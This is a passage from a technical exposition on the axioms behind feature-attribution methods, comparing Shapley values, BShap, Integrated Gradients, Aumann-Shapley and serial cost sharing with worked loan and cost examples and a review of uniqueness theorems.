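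Averaging over many baselines can also hide large effects. Merrick and Taly explained a model's prediction of 210 bicycle rentals in an hour. The hour of the day got an average share of only 3, but in more than 60% of the comparisons with individual baselines, its share was the largest in magnitude of any feature. These shares were sometimes positive and sometimes negative, so they mostly cancelled out in the average. Merrick and Taly recommend looking at the spread of the shares before relying on the average.

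### Whether the lift is arbitrary

Merrill, Ward and colleagues (2019), in *Generalized Integrated Gradients*, argue that this freedom undermines Shapley values as explanations of models. They define a lift as any rule that gives 0 to the empty group, f(x) to the full group, and any values to the groups in between. One of their lifts gives 0 to every group except the full one, so all features get equal shares. Another gives f(x) − i to the group missing only feature i, and 0 to all smaller groups. With three features and an output of 6, the first lift gives shares of 2, 2 and 2, while the second gives 1.5, 2 and 2.5. (Their printed general formula for the second lift is wrong, but the shares are unequal.) They conclude that a model has no unique set of Shapley values.

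The conclusion is correct, but these lifts are a weak reason for caution. Nobody would want an explanation that depends on how the features are numbered, and both lifts can give credit to features that the model ignores, so requiring the dummy axiom for f rules them out. The comparisons between baselines are better evidence for the objection, because the baseline lifts are all serious proposals and still give different shares.

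Merrill and colleagues contrast this with the Aumann-Shapley value (the basis of Integrated Gradients), which they describe as unique for a given model. But that value explains the difference between two inputs, so it needs a baseline too. With the same model, explicand and baseline, BShap also gives exactly one answer, so the comparison is unfair to Shapley values if only the Aumann-Shapley method starts with a baseline.

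They allow one exception, for models that can process missing values. Such a model has its own output for an applicant whose income is unavailable, which provides a natural lift. Even then, the explanation depends on how the model treats missing values. If it penalises applicants who leave income blank, the game compares a low income with a penalised blank.

Defenders of interventional Shapley can reply that the arbitrariness ends once they specify what it means for a feature to be absent. Suppose a lender fixes a baseline and gives absent features their baseline values. The model then has 2ⁿ corner values, its outputs at every combination of the n features' explicand and baseline values. These outputs define a finite game, so Shapley's theorem applies exactly, whether or not the model is smooth and whether or not income could have taken other values. Averaging over several baselines also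 gives a finite game, because the players stay the same.

For any eight numbers, there is a model of income, debt and age, even a smooth one, that has them as its corner values. Models can therefore generate every game with these three features as players. This matters because the axioms can fail to single out one rule when they apply only to a restricted class of games. Van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, uses this link between models and games to prove a version of the uniqueness theorem for explanations. His proof includes the symmetry condition that Lundberg and Lee wrongly thought redundant. It also assumes that different groups of features produce different inputs. If the applicant and the baseline have the same age, age is a null player because switching it changes nothing.

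This reply establishes the third premise of the uniqueness argument for the game the lender chose, but it does not show that the lender chose the right game. The conditional lift also produces a finite game, and the theorem applies to it just as exactly, so a preference for the interventional lift needs another justification, such as the dummy axiom for f or the causal argument. Sundararajan and Najmi prove a separate uniqueness theorem for BShap using axioms about the model itself, but it requires more than the four basic axioms.

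The corner values may not contain everything about the model that an explanation should reflect. Van Batenburg notes that Shapley values depend only on the outputs that enter the game, not on how the model behaves elsewhere. For example, two loan models could have the same eight scores even if one lowers the score steadily as income drops from $50,000 to $30,000 and the other lowers it all at once at $31,000. Income's Shapley value would be 80 of the 160 points in both. If the applicant earned $2,000 more, with the same debt and age, the first model would raise the score by 10 points and the second by 100. Shapley's theorem can't settle whether an explanation of the 540 should reflect that difference, because the two models produce the same game.

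## What the Aumann-Shapley theorem proves about a continuum of players

In Shapley's games, an input such as income either changes fully or not at all. Robert Aumann and Shapley extended the theory to games in which it can change partially. They set out their axioms in *Values of Non-Atomic Games, Part I* (1968) and published the full theory as a book in 1974.

Suppose the lender's model is smooth. Let a measure how far income has moved from the baseline's $50,000 (a = 0) to the applicant's $30,000 (a = 1), and let b and c do the same for debt and age. The following formula reproduces all eight scores in the loan table:

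points lost = 60a + 50b + 10c + 40ab²

The square doesn't affect those scores, because b is always 0 or 1 in them. It affects the score only when debt has changed partway. If income has changed fully and debt halfway, the joint term subtracts 10 points, whereas 40ab would subtract 20.

### Players without weight

The players of a non-atomic game are the points of a set I, which can be the interval from 0 to 1. The coalitions are the measurable subsets of I, roughly those that have a well-defined length. As in the finite case, a game v assigns a worth to each coalition.

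A measure assigns each coalition a size, and the combined size of two coalitions with no members in common is the sum of their sizes. It is non-atomic if every single player has size zero, just as a single point on a line has no length. In the simplest non-atomic games, a coalition's worth depends only on one such size, for example v(S) = μ(S)², where μ is the measure. In others, it depends on several sizes, such as the coalition's total income and total debt.

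Every individual in such a game is a null player, so a list of individual shares would contain only zeros. A value therefore assigns each game v a function φv, where φv(S) is the share of coalition S. If two coalitions have no players in common, the share of their union is the sum of their shares.

### The axioms and the theorem

Neyman (2001), in *Values of Games with Infinitely Many Players*, gives Aumann and Shapley's definition of a value. It has four conditions. Linearity and efficiency are the same as for finite games, and the other two are:

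- Positivity: if extra players never lower a coalition's worth, no coalition gets a negative share.
- Symmetry: if we relabel the players, the shares move with the labels. This applies to every relabelling, meaning every one-to-one matching of the players with each other that keeps measurable sets measurable.

The definition omits the dummy axiom because that axiom follows from the other conditions in many cases, including the one below. The definition also adds positivity to Shapley's axioms, and the proof needs positivity to handle limits.

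Aumann and Shapley proved that exactly one value exists on a space of games called pNA. This space consists of all weighted sums of powers of non-atomic measures of total size 1, such as μ(S)² or μ(S)³, and the limits of those sums. A sequence of games approaches a limit if the total amount by which their difference from the limit rises and falls, as a coalition grows from nobody to everybody, shrinks to zero. The space includes every game of the form f(μ₁(S), …, μₙ(S)) in which f is continuously differentiable and the μᵢ are non-atomic measures, so it covers the loan formula.

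### How the proof divides the joint points

The proof starts with games that depend on a single measure, v(S) = f(μ(S)). A relabelling that preserves the size μ(S) of every coalition leaves such a game unchanged, so by symmetry it must also leave the shares unchanged. Only multiples of μ are unchanged by every such relabelling. Efficiency requires the shares to add up to the total worth, so a coalition with 30% of the total size must get 30% of the total worth, whatever the function f.

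Linearity extends this to games with several measures. Let a(S) and b(S) be the fractions of the income change and the debt change that coalition S contains. The product in the loan formula is a combination of cubes:

6ab² = (a + 2b)³ − 2(a + b)³ + a³ − 6b³

Each cube depends on one measure. The first is worth 27 for the full group. Income accounts for one third of its measure, a + 2b, so income gets 9 and debt gets 18. The second term subtracts 8 from each, the third adds 1 to income, and the fourth subtracts 6 from debt. The totals are 2 for income and 4 for debt, so income gets one third of the 40 joint points and debt gets two thirds. Adding their separate effects gives 73⅓ for income, 76⅔ for debt and 10 for age, compared with Shapley values of 80, 70 and 10.

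The last step extends the result from sums of powers to their limits, which make up the rest of pNA. Positivity and efficiency together guarantee that games close to each other have shares close to each other, so once the axioms determine the shares for all sums of powers, they also determine them for the limits.

### The diagonal formula

For smooth games there is a shorter way to calculate the value. If v(S) = f(μ₁(S), …, μₙ(S)), then

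φv(S) = the sum, over all i, of μᵢ(S) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (tμ₁(I), …, tμₙ(I)) dt

The integral averages a partial derivative of f along the diagonal, the straight line from the empty coalition to the full one. On this line a, b and c all equal t. The derivative of 40ab² with respect to a is then 40t², which averages 13⅓, and the derivative with respect to b is 80t², which averages 26⅔. These are the same shares as before.

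The straight line comes from the random orders in Shapley's original formula. Suppose the lender divides each feature's change into k equal units and treats every unit as an indivisible player. Each unit gets an arrival time drawn at random between 0 and 1, which makes all orders equally likely. By time t, about a fraction t of the debt units have arrived, and the variance of that fraction is t(1 − t)/k. At the halfway point, its standard deviation is 5 percentage points with 100 units and 0.05 with a million. When k is large, the units that arrive before any given unit are almost certain to include nearly equal fractions of the income, debt and age units, so the new unit's marginal contribution is close to the derivative at a point on the diagonal.

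The Shapley values of these finite games approach the Aumann-Shapley shares as the units get smaller:

| Units per feature | Income | Debt | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 70 | 10 |
| 2 | 76.7 | 73.3 | 10 |
| 10 | 74 | 76 | 10 |
| 100 | 73.4 | 76.6 | 10 |
| Limit | 73.3 | 76.7 | 10 |

The features can have different numbers of units. Neyman gives the general result for continuously differentiable f, which requires only that the largest unit's weight shrink to zero.

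The value of such a game depends only on coalitions whose mix of players nearly matches that of the whole population. Suppose the lender lowered the score from 640 to 600 for someone with the applicant's income but the baseline's debt and age, and left the model unchanged near the straight line between the baseline and the applicant. Income's Shapley value would change by 13⅓ points, but its Aumann-Shapley share would stay the same.

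### Games outside pNA

No value exists on the space of all games with a continuum of players, so any uniqueness theorem has to specify a class of games. A somewhat larger space than pNA also has exactly one value. This larger space includes functions of a single measure that jump partway, such as a shareholder vote that passes with 60% of the shares. In that game, the value gives each coalition its fraction of the votes.

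Uniqueness can fail on smaller spaces of games, as it does for strictly monotone finite games. *Values of non-atomic vector measure games* (Hart and Neyman, 1988) gives examples of subspaces of pNA with more than one value. It also shows that the axioms do not always make a value a weighted sum of the game's measures. A value must take this form if each measure covers its own separate block of players, because of symmetry within the blocks.

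Sergiu Hart and Dov Monderer found a condition that restores uniqueness on many subspaces of smooth games. The subspace must include all non-atomic measures and, for every game in it, all subgames in which only some players are active. As in the finite case, the lender does not have to consider unrelated models. But the definition of a value still requires the subspace to include every relabelled copy of the loan game.

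When there is a kink on the diagonal, the shares can depend on the relative sizes of the units, even if all the units are tiny. Suppose a product needs equal amounts of three ingredients, so a coalition's worth is the smallest fraction it has of any ingredient. A random sample has almost the same fraction of all three, so tiny chance differences determine which is scarcest. If all the units are equally small, each ingredient is the scarcest a third of the time and gets a third of the total. But if the units of the first ingredient are far larger than the others, though still tiny, its fraction varies far more. It is then the scarcest about half the time, and the shares approach ½, ¼ and ¼.

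The finite Shapley values therefore have no common limit in this game, or in a game that requires 60% of each of two different measures. In the ingredients game, the axioms still give an answer wherever a value exists, because relabelling can exchange the three ingredients, so each must get a third. Mertens (1988) proved in *The Shapley Value in the Non Differentiable Case* that a value exists even for games with kinks all along the diagonal. His formula averages derivatives over small random deviations from the diagonal.

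### From players to features

To apply the theorem to a model f with a baseline of zero and an explicand x with positive entries, we can give each feature its own block of players. Let Iᵢ be the block for feature i, and let μᵢ(S) be the amount of feature i that coalition S contains. The whole block contains the amount xᵢ, and the other blocks contain none of it. The game is

v(S) = f(μ₁(S), …, μₙ(S)) − f(0)

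In the diagonal formula for the coalition Iᵢ, every term except the i-th disappears, which leaves

share of feature i = xᵢ × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (tx) dt

This is the formula for Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline. For any other baseline x′, the players are units of the change from x′ to x. The factor in front becomes xᵢ − x′ᵢ, and the derivative is evaluated at x′ + t(x − x′).

The construction assumes that the model has an output for every combination of partial changes, even though the formula uses only those on the line. It also assumes that units of different features can exchange labels. The loan calculation used the cube of a + 2b, which puts income and debt on a common scale. Debt received twice as much as income because symmetry treats a unit of debt like any other player of the same weight. The same reasoning makes units of income and age interchangeable.

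The axiom only prevents the rule from giving a unit more or less credit because of the feature it belongs to. A dollar and a year can still have very different effects on the score, since the function f can treat them differently. But the axiom is much stronger than symmetry for a finite game, which exchanges whole features. A relabelling of the continuum can exchange half the income units with half the age units, which generally produces a game that no model of income, debt and age could generate in this way.

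Monderer showed that uniqueness still holds with only the relabellings that preserve one fixed measure of the population, provided the dummy axiom is added. Those relabellings can still exchange income units with age units if the two groups have the same size under that measure.

Uniqueness fails if units may exchange labels only within their own feature. Haimanko (2000) proved that the values are then random path values, which add up the partial derivatives along a path from baseline to explicand, possibly one drawn at random. The lender could, for example, change all the income first, then all the debt, then the age. This path attributes 60 to income, 90 to debt and 10 to age, and it satisfies linearity, efficiency, positivity and symmetry within each feature. So no theorem singles out Integrated Gradients for someone who accepts that every dollar of income should count alike but sees no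 reason to compare dollars with years.

### The same theorem as a rule for prices

Economists restated the theorem without a continuum of players. Billera, Heath and Raanan had used the Aumann-Shapley value to set telephone charges at Cornell University (Samet, Tauman and Zang, 1984). In 1982, Billera and Heath, in *Allocation of Shared Costs*, and Mirman and Tauman, in *Demand Compatible Equitable Cost Sharing Prices*, independently showed that axioms about costs and quantities lead to the same prices as the Aumann-Shapley value.

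Their setting is a producer who makes finitely many divisible goods. The cost function F gives the cost of any combination of quantities, is continuously differentiable and equals 0 when the producer makes nothing. A price rule takes the cost function and the quantities produced and returns a price per unit for each good. Samet and Tauman (1982), in *The Determination of Marginal Cost Prices under a Set of Axioms*, state five axioms for such a rule:

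- Cost sharing: the prices times the quantities add up to the total cost.
- Additivity: if the cost is the sum of two parts, such as labour and materials, each price is the sum of the prices for the parts.
- Rescaling: measuring a good in tons instead of kilograms multiplies its price by 1,000.
- Consistency: if the cost depends only on the total quantity of several goods, they all have the same price as a single good produced in that total quantity.
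- Positivity: if costs never fall when production rises, no price is negative.

Exactly one rule satisfies all five. If the producer makes quantities α, the price of good i is the average of ∂F/∂xᵢ along the line from 0 to α. Multiplying that price by the quantity αᵢ gives the Integrated Gradients formula, with the cost function F in place of the model and the quantities in place of the features.

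Samet and Tauman illustrate consistency with red and blue cars that cost the same to make. A lender's equivalent might be a model that uses only an applicant's total income, where a dollar of rent received should get as much credit as a dollar of wages. Consistency seems hard to dispute in these cases, but together with rescaling it also applies to features that have little in common. Suppose a model's output depends only on income plus $500 for each year of age. If the lender measures age in units of 1/500 of a year, each unit has the same effect on the output as a dollar of income. The axioms then require a unit of age and a dollar of income to get equal credit, just as they do for red and blue cars. This is the relabelling assumption again, without infinitesimal players.

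*Cost sharing* (Haimanko, 2001) shows that the two axioms also imply the dummy axiom. If a good with price p has no effect on cost, we can replace its quantity in the cost function with 30% of one new good plus 70% of another. Rescaling and consistency make the new prices 0.3p and 0.7p. But neither new good affects the cost, so they are interchangeable and must have equal prices, which is possible only if p = 0. The argument compares cost functions with different numbers of goods, so a lender who relies on it needs a rule that works for models with any number of features.

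Without cost sharing, the other four axioms allow many rules. Each averages the marginal costs along the same straight line, but may give some parts of the line more weight than others. One of them puts all the weight on the endpoint, so it charges the marginal cost of the last unit. If producing x units of a single good costs x², that rule charges 20 per unit for 10 units and collects 200, twice the cost of 100. The Aumann-Shapley price is 10 per unit, which recovers the cost exactly.

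Haimanko extended the uniqueness result to piecewise linear cost functions and to some convex ones with kinks, using a price rule based on Mertens's value.

### When some players are indivisible

Many datasets, such as the Chinese farm-loan data, contain both amounts and categories. If we treat each continuous feature as a block of infinitesimal units and each categorical feature as a single indivisible player, the result is a mixed game. Game theorists call the indivisible players atoms and the continuum an ocean.

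Hart (1973), in *Values of Mixed Games*, showed that Aumann and Shapley's axioms no longer determine a unique value for games with both an ocean and atoms, because uncountably many values satisfy them. In all of his values, the ocean arrives at a steady rate between times 0 and 1, while each atom arrives at a random time. Each atom gets its expected marginal contribution, and the ocean gets what remains. Any continuous probability distribution of arrival times on that interval gives a value, provided it is the same for every atom.

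Suppose a lender's model subtracts up to 40 points for low income, but only from applicants who have defaulted before. It subtracts 40ad points, where a is again the fraction of the income change and d is 1 for a past default and 0 otherwise. If the default is added when income has moved a fraction t of the way, its marginal contribution is 40t. The default's share is therefore 40 times the average value of t.

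| When the default arrives | Default's share | Income's share |
|---|---|---|
| At any time, all equally likely | 20 | 20 |
| Within the first fifth of the interval | 4 | 36 |
| Within the last fifth of the interval | 36 | 4 |

All three divisions come from rules that satisfy linearity, efficiency, positivity and symmetry under every relabelling. A relabelled atom is still an atom, so symmetry doesn't relate an atom's share to the shares of the infinitesimal players and can't rule out any of the three. Hart's values differ only on mixed games. They all agree with the Shapley value when there are finitely many players and with the Aumann-Shapley value when there are no atoms. Neyman reports Haimanko's later result that, for smooth mixed games, every value is one of Hart's or a mixture of them.

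Hart concluded that the definition of a value needed an extra requirement that would leave only the uniform distribution. One candidate is to require that the value be the limit of the Shapley values of finite games in which many small players make up the ocean. Fogelman and Quinzii (1980) proved in *Asymptotic Value of Mixed Games* that for smooth mixed games this limit is Hart's value with uniform arrival times. A lender who accepts that requirement would divide the 40 points equally, but the four axioms alone would also allow the lender to give 36 of them to either feature.

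## Why the basic axioms allow many methods when features are continuous

Most models that people want to explain don't exactly fit either of the classical theories. They have a short list of features, just as Shapley's games have a short list of players, but a feature such as income can change by any fraction. Aumann and Shapley's theorem allows partial changes, but it assumes that the labels on units of different features can be swapped, so dollars and years count as players of the same kind. Economists have a theory for the case in between, where each player keeps a separate identity but can take part to any degree. They developed it to share costs among people who each demand some quantity of a good.

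### Three ways to share a cost

If farm 1 pumps 5 units of water from a well, farm 2 pumps 1 unit from the same well, and the cost is the cube of the total, together they owe 6³ = 216. Sundararajan and Najmi use the same function, f = (x₁ + x₂)³, as an example of a model, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an explicand of (5, 1). Dividing the bill between the farms is the same problem as dividing the model's output between its features.

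*Three Methods to Share Joint Costs or Surplus* (Friedman and Moulin, 1995) compares three solutions to problems of this kind. The Shapley-Shubik method, which is the cost-sharing version of BShap, adds each farm's whole demand at once and averages what each farm owes over the possible orders. If farm 1 comes first, it owes 125 and farm 2 owes the remaining 91. If farm 2 comes first, it owes 1 and farm 1 owes 215. On average, farm 1 owes 170 and farm 2 owes 46.

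The Aumann-Shapley method, which corresponds to IG, raises both demands together in proportion and charges each farm for its own additional water. Since an extra unit costs the same whichever farm pumps it, both farms pay an average of 36 per unit, so farm 1 owes 180 and farm 2 owes 36.

The third method is serial cost sharing, which Moulin and Shenker (1992) proposed in *Serial Cost Sharing* for people who share a technology with decreasing returns. The person with the smallest demand pays an equal share of what the total cost would be if everyone demanded that amount. If both farms pumped 1 unit, the cost would be 2³ = 8, so farm 2 pays 4. Farm 1 also pays 4, plus the remaining 208, for a total of 212.

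Serial cost sharing protects small users from large ones. If farm 1 pumped 50 units instead of 5, farm 2 would still owe 4 under serial cost sharing, but its bill would rise from 36 to 2,601 under Aumann-Shapley and from 46 to 3,826 under Shapley-Shubik. The protection depends on comparing one farm's units with the other's, which makes sense for water but is harder to justify when one feature is measured in dollars and another in years.

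### The three methods as paths

Multiplying each feature's change by the model's derivative at the explicand can give attributions that don't add up to the change in the model's output. Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, show this with a firm that buys a good abroad. Its spending is the quantity times the foreign price times the exchange rate. The quantity rises from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises by 86, from 4 to 90. But the derivatives at the end point give attributions of 18, 82.5 and 30, which add up to 130.5.

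Path methods solve this problem by moving from the baseline to the explicand gradually and updating the derivatives on the way. If γ(t) is the position at time t, then

share of feature i = ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (γ(t)) × γᵢ′(t) dt

Here γᵢ′(t) is the speed at which feature i is changing. In each short interval, a feature gets its own small change times the model's derivative with respect to that feature at the current point. These amounts add up to the change in the output over that interval, so the features' shares add up to the total change in the output. A feature that the model ignores has a derivative of zero everywhere, so its share is zero, and the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives. Every path method therefore satisfies efficiency, the dummy axiom and linearity.

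For the cube, the paths lie in a box with corners (0, 0), (5, 0), (0, 1) and (5, 1). IG follows the diagonal. The serial method raises all the features at the same rate and stops each one when it reaches its final value. BShap follows the edges, changing one feature at a time, and averages over all the orders. When only one feature changes, that feature gets credit for the entire change in the output, so BShap can be calculated from the output at the corners alone. With n features there are n! such paths, and Ward and colleagues use this description to compare interventional Shapley with methods that follow a single path.

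| Method | Path from (0, 0) to (5, 1) | Share of x₁ | Share of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| BShap | through (5, 0) and through (0, 1), averaged | 170 | 46 |
| IG | straight | 180 | 36 |
| Serial | straight to (1, 1), then straight to (5, 1) | 212 | 4 |

All three methods also satisfy symmetry. At the explicand (3, 3), they give each feature 108. At (5, 1), the axiom doesn't apply because the two features have different values.

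### Friedman's theorem

The three methods are only a small sample of those that satisfy efficiency, linearity and the dummy axiom. *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing* (Friedman, 2004) proves that the methods satisfying these axioms are exactly the weighted averages over monotone paths, which are paths along which no feature ever moves backwards. An earlier paper by Friedman notes that the average may need infinitely many paths. The weights can depend on the explicand, but they must be the same for every cost function.

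The reason is easiest to see when features move only in steps on a grid. If two models respond identically to every step of feature i, their difference doesn't depend on i, so linearity and the dummy axiom require i to get the same share in both. Feature i's share can therefore depend only on how much the output changes at each of its steps, and by linearity it must be a weighted sum of those changes.

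Efficiency then restricts the weights. When we add up the shares, every output except the first and the last must cancel, which happens only if the total weight on the steps into each intermediate point equals the total weight on the steps out of it. If no weight is negative, the weights describe a flow of one unit from the baseline to the explicand, and any such flow is a mixture of monotone paths.

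For the cube, x₁ gets between 125 and 215, because x₂ stays between 0 and 1 along any monotone path. Adding symmetry doesn't narrow this range. One rule switches the feature with the largest change first, and averages over the orders when changes are equal. It gives 125 to x₁ and 91 to x₂. The opposite rule gives 215 and 1. Both rules satisfy the four basic axioms, and so does any fixed mixture of them, so the axioms allow every division in between.

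Schut, van Liere and van Leeuwen (2026) give a practical example of this freedom in *Monte Carlo Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley (MMBS)*. Their method puts the features in a random order, moves a fixed number of them at a time along a straight line, and averages over the orders. Moving one feature at a time gives BShap, and moving all of them together gives IG. In the loan formula from the previous section, the applicant loses 60a + 50b + 10c + 40ab² points.

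| Features moved at a time | Income | Debt | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (BShap) | 80 | 70 | 10 |
| 2 | 77.8 | 72.2 | 10 |
| 3 (IG) | 73.3 | 76.7 | 10 |

Schut and colleagues prove that every member of this family satisfies the four basic axioms and four others, so even eight axioms don't determine which row is right. They chose the step size for speed. The pixels of a 28 by 28 image can be ordered in about 3.2 × 10¹⁹³⁰ ways, and they found that moving many pixels at once gave results very similar to sampled BShap in far less time.

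Friedman's theorem makes assumptions about costs that models need not satisfy. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) list them in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron Attributions*: the baseline is zero, the cost function is continuously differentiable and never falls when a demand rises, and no share is negative. A model's output can fall as a feature rises, and its attributions are often negative. The 2017 paper that introduced IG nevertheless applied the theorem to neural networks, and Lundstrom and colleagues prove that the resulting claim is false.

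Their counterexample is a path that moves backwards at some point. For the cube, such a path could raise x₂ from 0 to 3, then raise x₁ to 5, and then lower x₂ to 1. It gives x₁ a share of 485 and x₂ a share of −269, although raising x₂ never lowers the output. This division still satisfies efficiency, linearity and the dummy axiom. Unless another condition excludes it, the axioms allow even more methods for models than for costs.

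### The premise about corner values

Shapley's theorem uses the same four axioms but gets a single answer because it considers a smaller set of rules, those that use only the worths of the 2ⁿ groups. For the cube, those worths are the corner values 0, 125, 1 and 216. Anyone who cites the theorem to show that BShap is the only acceptable attribution method is therefore assuming that a method may use only the corner values.

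With that premise, one can prove uniqueness from axioms about the model, although the four basic ones aren't quite enough. The rule that switches the largest change first also uses only corner values, and it gives 125 and 91. The proof needs one more axiom, invariance to affine rescaling, which requires the shares to stay the same when a feature's unit, zero point or direction changes. For example, a temperature should get the same share in Celsius and Fahrenheit. The rule based on the largest change violates this axiom, because converting units can alter which change is largest.

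The proof then has four steps:

1. Rescale every feature so that it is 0 in the baseline and 1 in the explicand. By the new axiom, this doesn't affect the shares. (If a feature has the same value in both inputs, a function that ignores it can match all the corner values, so its share is 0.)
2. Replace the model with the multilinear function that has the same corner values. A multilinear function is a sum of products in which each feature appears at most once, and exactly one such function fits any set of corner values. Since the method uses only those values, the shares stay the same.
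3. Divide each product's coefficient equally among the features in it, as Shapley's proof does with a unanimity game. Symmetry applies because the rescaling gave all the features equal baseline values and equal explicand values.
4. Add up the shares, as linearity allows. The result is the Shapley value of the corner values, which is BShap.

For the cube, let a and b be the fractions by which x₁ and x₂ have changed. The multilinear function is 125a + b + 90ab. Splitting the 90 equally attributes 170 to x₁ and 46 to x₂.

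Sun and Sundararajan prove a related result for models that are multilinear, or that become multilinear once we subtract functions of single features. They do not need the corner-values premise, because on multilinear functions a path through the interior of the box gives the same shares as some weighted average over the edge paths. If we apply the serial path to the multilinear function for the cube, x₁ gets 206 and x₂ gets 10. A weighted average that puts 90% on the path that raises x₂ first and 10% on the path that raises x₁ first gives the same shares.

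IG does not satisfy the premise. The cube and its multilinear replacement have the same corner values, but IG gives 180 and 36 for the cube and 170 and 46 for the replacement. The shares differ because IG depends on how the function behaves along the diagonal, and halfway along it the cube's value is 27 while the replacement's is 85.5. The shares of 170 and 46 illustrate a general result by Guillermo Owen, which Sun and Sundararajan cite, that applying the Aumann-Shapley method to the multilinear function of a game always gives the game's Shapley value.

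IG therefore satisfies all four axioms about the model. Shapley's theorem doesn't exclude it because the theorem covers only rules based on the model's outputs at the corners. Excluding IG requires a separate argument that the outputs between the corners are irrelevant.

### Cutting the features into smaller players

The two methods are still closely related. If we divide each feature's change into smaller and smaller parts and treat each part as a player, the Shapley shares of a smooth model approach IG, as they did for the loan formula. Sundararajan and Najmi picture this as a grid inside the box. Each order of the players is a walk along the grid lines, and as the grid gets finer, the walks concentrate around the diagonal.

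For the cube, with m players per feature, the exact share is 180 − 10/m for x₁ and 36 + 10/m for x₂. The features can also have different numbers of players.

| Players for x₁ | Players for x₂ | Share of x₁ | Share of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 170 | 46 |
| 2 | 2 | 175 | 41 |
| 10 | 10 | 179 | 37 |
| 100 | 100 | 179.9 | 36.1 |
| 5 | 1 | 180 | 36 |
| a continuum | a continuum | 180 | 36 |
| a continuum | 1 | 182.5 | 33.5 |

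When x₁ has five players and x₂ has one, each of the six players contributes one unit to the sum. They are interchangeable, so each gets 36, and the result equals IG without taking a limit. In the last row, only x₁ is divisible, and the shares come from letting x₂ arrive at a random time while x₁ rises steadily.

Each row with finitely many players gives the only division that satisfies Shapley's axioms for its game. The theorem applies to all of these rows, so it can't determine how finely to cut the features. The grid argument shows that IG is a natural extension of the Shapley value, but it doesn't make IG the correct extension for someone who thinks each feature should be a single player.

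Belahcen and Mussard (2026), in *Aumann-SHAP*, turn the grid into a working method for explaining the difference between an input and an altered version that would get another result, such as a rejected loan applicant and a similar one whom the model would accept. They first split the difference into the pieces from Shapley's proof, one for each feature alone and one for each group of features acting together. The Shapley value divides each joint piece equally among the features in the group. Belahcen and Mussard instead measure how the joint effect builds up as the features change partway. To do this, they cut each feature's change into m steps and calculate the Shapley value of the steps. With m = 1, this gives the equal split. They prove that, if the joint effect is continuously differentiable, the shares approach the integral along the diagonal as the steps get smaller.

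Belahcen and Mussard test this on the model x₁x₂² + x₃, with all three features changing from 0 to 1. x₁ and x₂ jointly contribute 1. With m steps, x₁ gets 1/3 + 1/(6m) of that, which falls from a half towards a third as m grows. They call the split of one third to x₁ and two thirds to x₂ the "ground truth" and describe the equal split as biased. But that ground truth is the integral along the diagonal, so the test shows that their method converges to IG but doesn't show that IG is right. If x₁ and x₂ could only be 0 or 1, an equal split would be the natural answer.

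The choice of method can matter in practice. In one example from a German dataset of 1,000 loan applicants, the joint effect of checking account and credit history makes up about 0.132 of the improvement in the applicant's score. The Shapley value splits this equally, giving each feature 0.066. With five steps per feature, Aumann-SHAP gives 0.114 to the checking account and 0.018 to credit history. The two methods ranked the features differently for 17 of 138 applicants with low scores, or about 12%.

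Categorical features have no intermediate values, so Belahcen and Mussard use a weighted average of the outputs at the two endpoints. When every feature in a joint piece is categorical, this averaging makes the joint effect multilinear, and the split is equal for any number of steps. The uneven split in the loan example therefore requires running the model at intermediate values of at least one of the two features.

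In a comparison of two heart patients, the Shapley value and Aumann-SHAP gave cholesterol shares of opposite sign. The model's risk score was higher for the patient with heart disease, and a small part of the difference, 0.0103, came from cholesterol, maximum heart rate and an electrocardiogram measurement acting together. The Shapley value gave cholesterol 0.0034 of this joint effect, while Aumann-SHAP gave it −0.0044. Belahcen and Mussard call the positive share a sign error that could mislead doctors. It is an error only if the explanation should reflect partial changes, which Aumann-SHAP assumes. The model also consists of decision trees, whose output jumps, so Belahcen and Mussard's convergence theorem doesn't cover it.

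### When the methods agree

Ward and colleagues prove that IG and interventional Shapley give the same attributions when the model is the sum of a constant, functions of single features, and products of two features, each product with its own coefficient.

The choice of path doesn't affect how we attribute a function of a single feature. A function of income alone, for example, always contributes the same amount to income's share and nothing to any other feature's.

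For a product x₁x₂, the derivative with respect to x₁ is x₂. If the baseline is zero, x₁'s share is therefore the area under the path when x₁ is on the horizontal axis and x₂ is on the vertical axis. This area is zero if the path changes x₁ first, and it is the full rectangle of area x₁x₂ if the path changes x₂ first. The average of the two is half the rectangle, which is also the area under the diagonal. With more features, Ward and colleagues pair each order of changing the features with its reverse, and the deviations from the diagonal cancel in the same way.

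Some methods that satisfy the basic axioms disagree with IG and BShap. For the product x₁x₂ between (0, 0) and (5, 1), IG and BShap both give 2.5 to each feature. The serial path gives 4.5 to x₁ and 0.5 to x₂, because more of the rectangle between the two points lies under it than under IG's straight path.

Sun and Sundararajan had already proved a stronger result in 2011. The two methods agree for every baseline and explicand if and only if the model is the sum of a multilinear function and functions of single features. The condition allows products of three or more features, such as the spending of the firm that buys abroad. Both methods attribute 8.6 of the 86-point increase in that example to the quantity, 62.3 to the price and 15.1 to the exchange rate. The condition excludes x₁x₂², the cube and almost any neural network.

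Even for a very simple model, whether the methods agree can depend on which output the lender explains. Logistic regression adds up the effects of the features to get the log-odds of default and then converts the result into a probability. The methods agree on the log-odds, because these are a sum of functions of single features, but generally disagree on the probability. Suppose debt raises the log-odds by 3 and income by 1, taking them from −4 to 0 and the probability of default from 1.8% to 50%. IG attributes about 36 percentage points to debt and 12 to income, while BShap attributes about 35 and 13.

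## The further axioms that single out one method

Many methods satisfy the four basic axioms, so a uniqueness theorem for continuous features needs extra conditions. Researchers have proposed several, some of which single out IG and others BShap.

### The original claim for Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan made the first claim of this kind in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), the paper that introduced IG. They turned to axioms because they found experiments inconclusive. A common experiment is to alter the pixels with the largest attributions and check whether the network's score drops. But the score may drop only because the altered picture is unlike anything in the training data. They could not think of a test that would reliably distinguish a bad attribution method from a badly behaved model.

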